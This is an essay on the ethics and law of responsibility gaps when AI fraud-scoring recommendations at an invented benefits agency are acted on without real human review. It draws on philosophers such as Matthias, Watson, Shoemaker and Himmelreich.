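# Who answers for AI recommendations that are acted on without human review

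## What it means to answer for a decision, and where people stand in an automated one

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use computer systems that learn from past cases to recommend what to do with new ones, such as stopping a payment, refusing a claim or rejecting an applicant. Sometimes nobody studies the recommendation before it is acted on, either because the action follows automatically or because the person who must approve it approves everything. Some recommendations are wrong, and the people affected lose money, a job or a benefit. They may reasonably want to know who answers for the mistake.

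One troubling possibility is that nobody answers for an AI recommendation acted on without human review. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a harm calls for holding someone responsible but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. Whether such gaps exist depends on what "responsible" means and on what the people involved with the system could know and do.

### An invented benefits agency

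A hypothetical benefits agency, whose figures here are all invented, uses a model (a program trained on the agency's past fraud cases) to score every payment from 0 to 1. The model recommends suspending any payment that scores 0.8 or above. It makes 4,800 such recommendations a month, of which 5%, or 240, are wrong because the claimant was entitled to the payment. Fraud that the model misses is a separate kind of error and is not included in the 240.

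The agency can run this system in several ways without changing the model or its mistakes. In version A, suspension is automatic. In version B, one officer signs off 240 cases a day at two minutes each, which takes eight hours without a break and clears the month's 4,800 cases in twenty days. A sign-off is a recorded approval, whether or not anyone examined the case. About twelve of the recommendations the officer sees each day will be wrong, and nothing will distinguish them from the others. In version C, officers have the case file, time to review it and the authority to refuse the recommendation.

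### What "responsible" can mean

In the plainest sense, being responsible for a result means being *a* cause of it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses this sense and borrows a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element in some set of conditions that together suffice for the result. Many people can meet this test for the same decision. In version B, the officer's click helps to cause a suspension, but so do the choice of 0.8 as the threshold and the work of whoever trained the model. Meeting the test says little about whether someone is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who may be blameless even though he caused an explosion, because he had no reason to expect that flipping a switch would set it off.

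In his 1996 article "Two Faces of Responsibility", the philosopher Gary Watson divided moral responsibility into attributability and accountability. A decision is attributable to a person when it expresses that person's value judgements, and the person is accountable for it when others may fairly blame or sanction them. Watson separated the two because holding people accountable means making demands and treating them adversely when they fail to meet them, which raises questions of fairness that do not arise when we merely ask whose decision it was. For example, a cruel act may fully express the character of a man whose upbringing made decency overwhelmingly hard to learn. The act is his, but there may be a case for blaming him less.

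David Shoemaker added a third sense, answerability, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). A person is answerable when others may rightly ask her to explain and justify what was done. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024), a study of software that supports human decisions, uses the word slightly differently, to mean the *ability* to give such a justification. It is better to distinguish the duty from the ability, because a person can owe an explanation that she is unable to give.

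Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it may or may not require fault. Negligence does require it. Under the common-law test set out by Porter and colleagues, the defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, the breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must fall within the scope of the duty. Vicarious liability, by contrast, makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs, however careful the employer was.

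In a hiring decision, a person can be responsible in some of these senses but not others. Zeiser describes Susan, a recruiter who uses an AI tool to rank applicants for a post. She cannot see exactly how the tool weighs work experience against education, or how it handles her company's commitment to gender balance. If she follows the ranking and turns down a strong candidate, she has caused the rejection, but the decision is only partly hers because it rests on weightings she never endorsed. On Zeiser's account, this holds even if the weightings happen to match her own. The candidate may rightly ask her for reasons, and she has few to give. She may still deserve blame, since relying on a tool one does not understand can be negligent. If the rejection was unlawful, her employer may have to pay, even though nobody else there looked at the application.

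Some philosophers reject this division. Replying to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, a person is responsible for her contempt for someone because it makes sense to demand that she justify it, but she is not responsible for her height because that demand would make no sense. Smith treats what Shoemaker calls accountability as answerability in cases where a person has violated an obligation to others. Others, called attributionists, hold that attributability is enough for blame, even for things outside the person's control. Porter and colleagues take attributability to be necessary but not sufficient for accountability, while Zeiser points out that a manager sometimes takes the blame for an employee's decision.

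This disagreement is partly about words. Porter and colleagues use "attributability" for voluntary and informed authorship, whereas Zeiser uses it for decisions that carry a person's own values, so both can be right under their own definitions. The attributionist challenge is more substantive, because if it succeeds, lack of control is no excuse and much of the worry about automated decisions disappears. Smith's view is less disruptive. Even if one concept underlies all three, the questions of who is to blame, who made the decision and who can justify it remain separate, and in an office that uses a model they can easily have different answers.

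### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of blame set two conditions. The control condition is that the person could have influenced the outcome in a relevant way. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, the facts that mattered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually regard each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient.

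Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can have the control needed for responsibility without being able to do otherwise. In his example, Jones decides on an action by himself, while Black stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible for what he did. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most influential of its type, concluded that responsibility requires "guidance control". The action must come from the person's own way of deciding, which must be responsive to reasons. Someone who would behave identically whatever the reasons were, for instance under hypnosis, lacks this control.

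Critics dispute whether Frankfurt's story leaves Jones without alternatives, but both readings of control are useful in an office. If the agency's software gave an officer no way to refuse, she could not have done otherwise. If it had a refuse button and she would have approved any file, she had an alternative, but it is hard to see her approval as guided by reasons in the case.

The knowledge condition has more parts. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. For John to be blameworthy, it seems that he must be aware of four things: what he is doing (starting a treadmill, as opposed to switching on a light), the features that make it wrong, its possible consequences, and that he could do something else. Each requirement has critics. For consequences, the usual standard is what a person could reasonably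 have foreseen. Some philosophers say John must have believed that Mary might suffer that very injury, while others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt.

That last disagreement matters in the agency's case. Managers who know the error rate know that about 240 suspensions a month will be wrong, but not whose. They easily meet the looser standard. The stricter one leaves them more room to argue, particularly if a suspension leads to something worse that they never considered, such as an eviction.

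Ignorance can excuse, then, but most philosophers agree that it does not excuse fully when it is the person's own fault. If John threw away the operating booklet unread, he committed what Holly Smith calls a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later, and the blame for what follows traces back to it. Michael Zimmerman and others object that John is blameworthy for discarding the booklet only if he knew at the time that discarding it was wrong. If he did not, one has to find an earlier fault that explains *that* ignorance, and so on backwards, until very little blame is left. Their opponents reply that this argument demands too much conscious awareness. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, although she was not thinking about the allergy at all. Because the knowledge condition includes the words "should have known",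 it allows her to be blamed, as ordinary practice does.

### From advice to automatic execution

What a person can know and control depends heavily on where the agency puts her. There are five main places.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| She decides, with the recommendation as advice | The payment continues | The whole decision, including the grounds for it |
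| She approves each case | The payment continues | Whether this suspension goes ahead |
| She may veto within a time limit | The suspension takes effect when time runs out | Whether it takes effect, if she reaches the case in time |
| She audits afterwards | The suspension has already taken effect | Whether it lasts, what the agency repays, and how it treats later cases; the weeks without money are past changing |
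| She sees nothing (automatic execution) | The suspension takes effect | Nothing in the individual case |

Version A belongs in the last row of the table, and Version B belongs in the second. Version C could belong in either of the first two rows, depending on whether the officers start from the file or from the recommendation.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that approval and veto differ in kind. A human "in the loop" is a necessary part of the process, which yields no result without her contribution. A human "on the loop" stands outside the normal chain of events but can prevent, modify or override its result. Baum and Laux argue that only the second role is oversight. This is a problem for many approval procedures, because someone who must click "approve" on every case but judges none of them is in the loop without overseeing anything. The European Data Protection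 Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, seems to take a similar view. According to *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, the regulator lists as a myth the idea that human supervision stops a decision from being automated.

Each position has a drawback. Approving every case gives the tightest control, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), but it is slow, and under heavy volume it becomes rubber-stamping. Reviewing overall performance works at any volume but detects harm to individuals late. Audits also detect it late. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which applies Baum and Laux's scheme, classes periodic review as "asynchronous" oversight, in which people can make corrections, but only after the event.

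Reviewers can be limited by their authority as well as by timing. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends distinguishing between people who can only review a system, people who can intervene in it, and people who have final authority over what it does. If an agency lets an officer flag doubtful cases but has somebody else decide them, she is only a reviewer, whatever her job title.

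Even the top row of the table is less secure than it looks. Baum and Laux ask whether the person judges cases independently of the system, or whether the system's way of representing a case has become part of how the person judges it. An officer who opens a file already marked 0.93 may never find out what she would have thought without the number. She may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong.

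### Who might have to answer

Only people and institutions, not the model itself, can answer for an automated decision. Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and they argue that AI systems lack moral agency because these systems cannot choose to act differently.

The developer built the model, chose its training data and knows more than anyone about how it behaves in testing, but may know very little about what the agency does with a score of 0.8. The deployer, here the agency, is the organisation that uses the system and decides what happens to its recommendations. Porter and colleagues allow that institutions can bear both moral and legal responsibility, although they think an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its members.

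One of those members is the manager who sets the threshold and the workflow. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would reduce suspensions, probably including wrong ones, and let more fraud through. The same manager chooses between versions A, B and C, and sets the two minutes in version B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a principle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio that a person who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided that the knowledge condition holds. On that principle, the manager can be responsible for what happens to claimants even though none of these choices concerns a particular claimant. But being named on an organisation chart is not enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that responsibility should not fall on a manager who neither understands the system nor can change it.

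The last person is the reviewer, who is assigned to check a recommendation before or after it takes effect. Version A has no reviewer. In the other two versions the reviewer is the person closest to the harm and the easiest to find, but that is a poor reason to start with her. Porter and colleagues propose tests for whether an organisation has assigned a duty properly, including that the person can realistically carry it out with the support available and that it does not conflict with her other tasks. The officer in version B has to catch about twelve wrong suspensions a day while closing a case every two minutes. Her duty seems badly assigned on both tests, regardless of how well she performed it.

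## The responsibility gap argument, and whether it covers systems that recommend from past data

It seems unfair to blame the officer in version B if she had no real chance of catching the wrong suspensions, but the others have excuses too. The developer never saw the claimants' files, and the manager could not tell which suspensions would be wrong. In *The responsibility gap* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2004), Matthias developed excuses like these into a general argument about machines that learn. He was not writing about benefits agencies, and much of his argument depends on features that their systems may lack.

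### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. An operator who runs a machine as its manufacturer specified accepts responsibility for what it does, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. The operator is responsible because she has control over the machine. The manual tells her what to expect, so she can decide how to use it. Sometimes nobody has enough control. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute radio delay, and it falls into a hole, society blames no one and shares the cost.

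Matthias thinks learning machines will make such cases common, including cases where the harm is much harder to dismiss. His argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she knows the relevant facts and has enough control over the machine.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, which its makers did not write and cannot read, and it may go on learning while in use.
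3. So neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what the machine will do in a particular case.
4. Human supervision often cannot restore the missing control, because it is impossible in principle or for economic reasons.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

*Conclusion:* there is a growing class of machine actions for which it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

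The first four premises produce the gap. The fifth is there because society could otherwise close it by giving up the machines.

Matthias supports the second premise with a short history of programming. A conventional programmer writes every statement herself and can inspect the program at any time, so she is responsible for its errors. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, and its makers can only check it by running test cases. Systems that use reinforcement learning improve by trial and error and keep changing after they enter service. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but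 the lift learns partly by making mistakes, and nobody could have predicted this one.

In a footnote, Matthias argues that the lift's record does not settle who is responsible for an error. Even a statistic such as 97% of lifts running within 1% of their best performance, he says, is no guarantee against errors. In another footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the dangers, but he sets this aside as a different point.

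Matthias's example closest to a recommender is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images of biopsy samples, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and took much less care to avoid false alarms. A false alarm does not immediately threaten life, but it can cause great financial, practical and emotional trouble. Matthias argues that the programmer is not responsible for that trouble, because he did the best he could by favoring the less dangerous kind of error, and people knew the machine's limitations beforehand.

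Matthias rejects what he calls the "trivial solution" of having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the program is meant for places that have no expert. He writes that nobody would need the machines if every one could have an expert beside it. He later extends the point to machines that have information their operators lack, such as car navigation systems, and to machines that handle too many variables too quickly for a person to follow, such as the controller of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building.

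Three years later, Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots". He held that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and he ruled out the plausible candidates, including the commander and the machine itself. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025) describes his view as being that such a weapon has enough autonomy to excuse the people behind it but too little to be responsible itself. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use these weapons, whereas Matthias thought society could not give up learning machines.

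However, Sparrow did not think unpredictability alone excused a commander. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, quotes him as saying that using a weapon whose actions merely cannot always be reliably predicted is like using long-range artillery, and the officer who decides to fire remains responsible. A model that scores benefit payments seems to be unpredictable only in this limited way.

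### How much of the argument applies to the agency

Developers often train a recommender on past cases and then freeze it, so that the same file always gets the same score. Even if the model is opaque, the agency can test it on old cases with known outcomes, or change one detail in a file and see whether the score changes. Matthias worried that nobody can fully check what a reinforcement learning system has learned, even indirectly, because it keeps changing. That worry does not apply to a frozen model. If the model is opaque, its scores are hard to explain, but the agency can still find out what they will be by running it.

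Periodic retraining brings back some of the difficulty. If a claimant never appeals against a wrong suspension and the agency records her case as fraud, the next version of the model will learn from that false record. But unlike Matthias's lift, which changes without anyone deciding that it should, the model changes only when people choose to retrain it. They also choose which cases to use, and they can test the new version before it replaces the old one.

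The lung-cancer program does not fit his argument very well either. His description does not require the program to keep learning after delivery, and he says its limitations were known beforehand. The programmer's excuse is that he did the best he could. The maker of a bridge or a drug could offer the same defense of reasonable care, and it only works for people who were in fact careful.

Matthias was also writing about machines that "decide on a course of action" and then act. A score of 0.93 stops a payment only if somebody at the agency has connected the score to the payment system with a rule such as "suspend at 0.8 or above". That rule is a conventional one-line program that anybody can read and change. By Matthias's own account, the programmer can rightly be responsible for the misbehaviour of a program like that. In version A, then, the score is an opaque guess about fraud, and a transparent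 rule turns that guess into a loss of income. The agency could have connected the same score to something milder, such as a letter asking for documents.

People also chose what the model would learn. Suppose the agency's records count every case in which the claimant failed to answer a letter as fraud. The model will then learn to predict both fraud and unanswered letters, and it will tend to give high scores to people who have recently moved house. Someone could have chosen to count only the cases that an investigator had confirmed. People also choose the threshold. The programmer in Matthias's own example made a similar choice when he accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. Matthias excuses him because he decided correctly. By that reasoning, a programmer who decided badly should not be excused.

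The premise about supervision is much more plausible for a remote village than for a benefits agency. The agency already has officers and files, and it could run version C if it paid for it. If a proper review took thirty minutes, 4,800 cases would take 2,400 hours a month, or fifteen officers working 160 hours each, compared with one officer in version B. Matthias counts economic reasons among those that make supervision impossible, but they differ from a village's lack of a pathologist, which the village can't fix just by deciding to. The agency chooses to have less control if it doesn't hire fourteen more officers, recommend fewer suspensions, or leave payments running until someone reaches the file.

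It also matters little that the model has drawn on more past cases than an officer could ever read, because she can check whether this claimant was entitled to the payment without recomputing the score. The file and a phone call will often settle that. Other recommendations are harder to check. If a model predicts that a job applicant will resign within a year, no file contains the answer, and a reviewer can only compare her own guess with the model's. Speed can also be an obstacle. A bank has seconds to decide whether to stop a card payment, so nobody can study the case first, although somebody can call the customer afterwards and release the money.

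The easiest claim to doubt here is that society cannot do without these machines. Matthias's examples are planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis. Agencies can pay benefits without a model and check a sample of claims by hand, though they would probably miss more fraud.

A narrower version of the third premise survives. The agency has a good deal of control over the system because the model is frozen, people can understand the rule, and the agency employs officers. But nobody there knows in advance which recommendations are wrong, so the argument now depends on whether that ignorance is an excuse.

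### What people can foresee from an error rate

Suppose that each of the agency's recommendations has a 5% chance of being wrong and that the errors are independent, so one error doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance that a hundred recommendations in a row are all right is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the chance that at least one is wrong is about 99.4%. An officer who sees 240 cases a day would have an error-free day about once in 220,000 days. The monthly number of errors would average 240 and fall between roughly 210 and 270 in nineteen months out of twenty.

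This gives an obvious reply to Matthias. The managers could not foresee a particular error, but they could foresee with near certainty that the system would wrongly stop payments to a few hundred people. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, makes the same reply without using numbers. It argues that the kinds of accident an autonomous system can cause are limited, and that a user who has not thought about them has neglected a duty.

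Matthias anticipated this reply in his footnote about the lifts, but he asked for too much. An error rate does not guarantee that any particular decision is right, but we do not require such a guarantee before holding people responsible for other risks. A restaurant that knows one in twenty of its oysters is bad cannot defend itself by saying that it did not know which one. Matthias also set aside the question of whether someone should have sold the lifts in that condition, which is close to what a wrongly suspended claimant would want to ask about the agency's model.

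However, the calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is very unlikely for a model trained on past cases because it gives similar scores to similar files. If many past fraudsters had incomes that jumped from month to month, the model will have learned to treat an irregular income as a sign of fraud. It will then be wrong about many honest seasonal workers for the same reason. A group of officers would have different prejudices, so they would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

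Suppose that 300 of the month's 4,800 recommendations concern seasonal workers and that 180 of those are wrong, compared with 60 of the other 4,500. The total number of errors is still 240. The table compares this case with one in which errors are independent and with an extreme case in which they come in whole batches.

| How the errors fall | Wrong suspensions expected in a month | Chance that a batch of 100 contains at least one |
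|---|---|---|
| Independently, at 5% each | 240 | 99.4% |
| Mostly on seasonal workers | 240 | About 74% if the batch has no seasonal workers, practically certain if it has nothing else |
| In batches of 100 that are all wrong or all right | 240 | 5% |

The expected total is the same in each row because an average does not depend on whether errors are independent. However, the spread of errors across months does. In the extreme case, about one month in twelve would have no wrong suspensions, while others would have several hundred.

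Clustering weakens the foreseeability reply in one respect. Last year's error rate is a good guide to this year's only if the claimants are similar. If a new law creates a type of payment that did not exist when the developer trained the model, the model may be wrong about nearly everyone who receives it, and no one could have foreseen that from the 5% error rate.

On the whole, however, I would expect clustering to leave managers with less of an excuse.

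People can find errors that share a cause. An agency that checked a sample of its suspensions and compared error rates by type of claimant would soon find that 60% of its suspensions of seasonal workers were wrong. An officer who then opened a seasonal worker's file would know that the recommendation was probably wrong, which is close to knowing about the individual case. If nobody at the agency checked a sample, they still seem to meet the knowledge condition, because it includes what they "should have known".

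### From a known rate to a single claimant

Suppose Ana, a seasonal worker, is one of the 240 and goes six weeks without money. Is the manager to blame?

Himmelreich discusses a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone bombs soldiers who have signaled that they want to surrender. By his definition, a person controls an outcome if she can give an order that would lead to it in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not occur if she didn't give the order. The commander does not control whether the drone bombs these soldiers, because in similar situations it would have picked other targets or none. But there would be no bombing without the order, so the commander does control whether some targets *might* be bombed. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome and argues that control over it is enough to satisfy the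 control condition.

He supports this with the case of a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer has no control over which victim dies, yet he seems undeniably responsible.

The agency's manager arguably has more control than the commander. As long as the model and Ana's file don't change, the system will suspend her payment every time the manager switches it on, and won't if the manager leaves it off. But the manager doesn't know that Ana is one of the people the system will get wrong.

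The killer also intends to murder, which the manager does not. Himmelreich's mountain rescue case is a better comparison. A commander orders rangers to attempt a rescue that everyone knows is risky, and both the injured climber and a ranger die. The commander has to answer for taking the risk, and perhaps apologise, but may not deserve blame. According to Himmelreich, blame depends on the evidence the commander had, the duties of the role, and whether the decision was negligent or reckless. His argument is about control, and he leaves open when a commander is blameworthy.

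A known error rate therefore means the manager cannot claim that she could not have known of the risk, but she is blameworthy only if the risk was unreasonable to impose. She would have a decent defence if she had reduced the errors as far as she could, kept paying people until they had a chance to reply, and corrected mistakes within days. She would have very little defence if she had seen the figures for seasonal workers and left the system unchanged. To be blameworthy, she must also have had a choice. Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who could have decided against deploying the weapon, and a junior manager whose superiors ordered her to install the model may not have been in that position.

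Ana might still object that this makes the manager responsible for a risk to thousands of people, while she wants someone to be responsible for her six weeks without money. Himmelreich anticipates this objection. Three claims cannot all be true: the commander does not control the particular outcome, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for the particular outcome. Himmelreich rejects the third. Other philosophers reject the first by adopting a weaker notion of control, such as Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. Others reject the second, for instance by tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice that the person did control.

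*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also gives up the second claim. It describes a driver with epilepsy who knows he might have a seizure at the wheel but drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but few people would say he was not responsible for the injury. The chapter concludes that people who knowingly take a risk are responsible for the resulting harm, and it allows for a gap only where the consequences are unforeseeable or another condition for responsibility is not met. Ana would probably prefer this answer. In practice the two views differ less than they seem to, because under both we would look to the same manager and ask the same questions about how careful she was.

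### Other doubts about the gap, and what its defenders say

Several philosophers reject the gap on broader grounds. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that a harm caused by an autonomous machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of someone such as a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator. In their view, the important question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, in "Technologically Blurred Accountability?", also deny that the technology creates a gap in the ordinary practice of holding people responsible. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that there is an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the same harm.

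When many people are involved, it can be hard to find who is responsible, but that does not mean nobody is. The handbook chapter gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was poorly designed. It is difficult to say how much blame each person deserves, but nobody would conclude that no one was to blame.

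Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, are less confident that someone is always to blame when many people contribute to an outcome. They describe a car with an automated driving system, whose behaviour depends on its driver, the manufacturer, software companies, a regulator and data from other people's driving. If it crashes, each person may have a legitimate excuse, because none of them could reasonably have predicted or avoided the crash. The ferry case is consistent with this, since people on the ferry had plainly done things wrong. If everyone has taken reasonable care, no one is to blame, however many people were involved. But it would be odd to say that everyone took reasonable care in version B, where somebody gave one officer two minutes to examine each file.

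Other critics accept that nobody may be to blame but don't think this is new. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everybody took proper precautions. Simpson and Müller argued that we can accept such failures if the technology lowers the overall risk, minimizes the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they object that this argument comes close to begging the question, because engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while people disagree about what it means for AI. The objection is a good one for self-driving cars, but it has less force for a benefits agency, which already had a duty to decide claims correctly before it bought a model.

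Peter Königs takes a similar position. According to Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but thinks these need not be a problem. Champagne replies that this makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Champagne has a point on the usual definition, because a gap exists only where a harm *calls for* someone to be responsible. Königs could avoid the objection by saying that some of these harms are simply accidents and do not call for anyone to be responsible. The two would then disagree about which harms are accidents, which is a better question than whether to use the word "gap".

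One argument that gaps do not matter is that blame is only a means to other ends. The handbook chapter gives the example of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a platform for small online jobs, wrongfully blocking a worker's account. Having a programmer fix the software may be enough to prevent this from happening again, and there are ways to affirm a victim's dignity without blaming anyone, such as a funeral for someone who has died. For Ana, the equivalent might be back payment and a letter stating that she did nothing wrong. But someone needs a reason to send the letter and fix the model, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can legitimately escape blame will have less incentive to prevent harm.

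*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, a 2022 article by John Danaher, argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome because machines can relieve us of the heavy burden of making some tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something important. This argument does little to help the agency, because Ana was entitled to her payment, so there was a right answer in her case and the system got it wrong.

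Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) offers the more radical reply that people can hold an AI system itself to account by imposing sanctions on it and correcting its behaviour, much as they do with one another. Oimann and Tollon distinguish two views of responsibility that help in assessing this reply. On the first, facts about a person, such as whether she had control, determine whether it is appropriate to hold her responsible. On the second, which Peter Strawson defended in 1962, our practices of holding one another responsible, with reactions such as resentment, determine who *is* responsible. Oimann and Tollon found no author who believed in the gap and held the second view. Tigard's proposal makes more sense on that view, because a practice can change to include machines. Even so, correcting a model's behaviour amounts to retraining it. The agency should do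 that, but it would not give Ana an explanation or anyone to resent.

The sceptics' arguments work best against a complete gap, where nobody is responsible. A partial gap is harder to rule out. The handbook chapter, though itself sceptical, gives the example of a soldier who orders a drone to fire at a man it has identified as a terror suspect, but a manufacturing defect has made it identify the wrong man. The chapter suggests that most people would think the soldier less responsible than if he had shot the man with a pistol, because the information behind his decision did not come from him. As in version B, a human decides to follow a recommendation. The manufacturer can take the rest of the blame if it was careless, but if it was not, the total blame that people deserve may be smaller than the harm seems to call for.

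### Four gaps instead of one

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced with two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already divided responsibility gaps into four kinds. Their division is more useful for the agency because each kind involves a different failure, and a system can have one without the others.

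The first is a gap in *culpability*, where nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. This is the gap Matthias described, and it concerns what the previous section called accountability. For the reasons given above, a frozen recommender with a known error rate seldom produces it. It is most likely when the model fails on a new kind of case even though everyone took reasonable care to test and monitor the system. Even then it may be brief, because once complaints come in, people who carry on as before can no longer say they could not have known.

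Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the second a gap in *moral accountability*, but they mean by this what Shoemaker calls answerability. It occurs when people cannot explain their decisions to one another, as when a doctor relies on an AI diagnosis and cannot tell the patient the reasons for it. Recommenders produce this gap easily, including recommenders that are entirely predictable. The officer in version B can tell Ana that her case scored 0.93, and very little else. She still owes an explanation, or her agency does, so what is missing is the ability to give one. (Zeiser describes a related gap in attributability, where a decision does not fully express anyone's values.)

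The third gap, in *public accountability*, affects public bodies, which have to explain themselves to a forum that can question and judge them, such as a parliament or a court. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on research showing that, as public agencies adopted digital systems, much of the discretion of case managers who met claimants passed to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. Some of these programmers and analysts work for private companies that may be unwilling to disclose how their systems function. Virginia Eubanks, for example, found that contractors for some US states could not or would not explain why their systems for allocating welfare benefits had made mistakes. Agencies also share data, so a person with a wrong record may struggle to find out whom to ask.

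In the invented agency, choosing the threshold is a political decision, but it may look like a technical setting, and no legislator may ever hear of it. This can also happen with a system that does not learn from past cases, such as Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of benefits.

The last gap is in *active responsibility*, the duty to prevent harm. People may not realise they have this duty, or they may know it but lack the ability or motivation to act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a manager at an IT company who believes that her products benefit the public and that reducing their harmful effects is not her job. They also describe soldiers who know they must use a new weapon lawfully but have too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. The agency could easily have both problems. The developer may assume that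 wrongful suspensions are the agency's business, while the officer knows she ought to read the files but has only two minutes for each.

A gap in active responsibility does not have to lead to a gap in culpability. If nobody checked how the model treated seasonal workers because everybody thought it was someone else's job, then nobody was exercising active responsibility. Several people may still be to blame, such as whoever should have assigned the job.

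## When approving or overriding a recommendation makes a reviewer responsible

An agency might try to close these gaps by having an officer approve every suspension, so that every decision has a name on it. The name shows only who approved the suspension, and whether others can fairly hold that officer to account depends on what she could have done before approving it.

### Conditions for a responsible sign-off

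If an officer approves a suspension that turns out to be wrong, we would want to know five things before blaming her. Would the payment have continued if she had refused? Could she see the facts that would have revealed the mistake? Did she have time to look at them? Did she have the authority to refuse on her own judgement? Could she have refused without being punished, such as by a bad appraisal or the loss of her job?

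In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reach a similar list from a different question, namely when a person who oversees an AI system is effective at reducing its risks. She must have *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She must have *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about her situation, including the risks and what would avert them. She must have *self-control*, so that she can decide on any available course of action and follow through. She must also have *fitting intentions*, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

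On their account, a person is morally responsible if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. To be effective, an overseer must also have fitting intentions. They give the example of a racist who oversees a university's admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of color highly. If he meets the first three conditions, he is fully responsible for what he does, but his oversight is not effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same four conditions, concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

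Power and authority both fall under causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work. An officer has a pseudo-option if her supervisor reverses every refusal. Lack of time can undermine two of the conditions, because a few seconds may not be enough to understand a warning or, in extreme cases, to press the button. Self-control covers attention, which the first list left out. Monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so dull that a normal person cannot stay attentive, whatever powers she has.

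It is harder to say how a penalty for refusing affects responsibility. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. An officer who would lose a small bonus for refusing too often still has a real option, so she remains responsible on their definition. That seems right, but less so for an officer who would lose her job and her home. Fischer and Ravizza count coercive threats among the things that can undermine control. Even if the officer keeps her control, a heavy penalty is a reason to blame her less, because it limits what others can reasonably expect of her.

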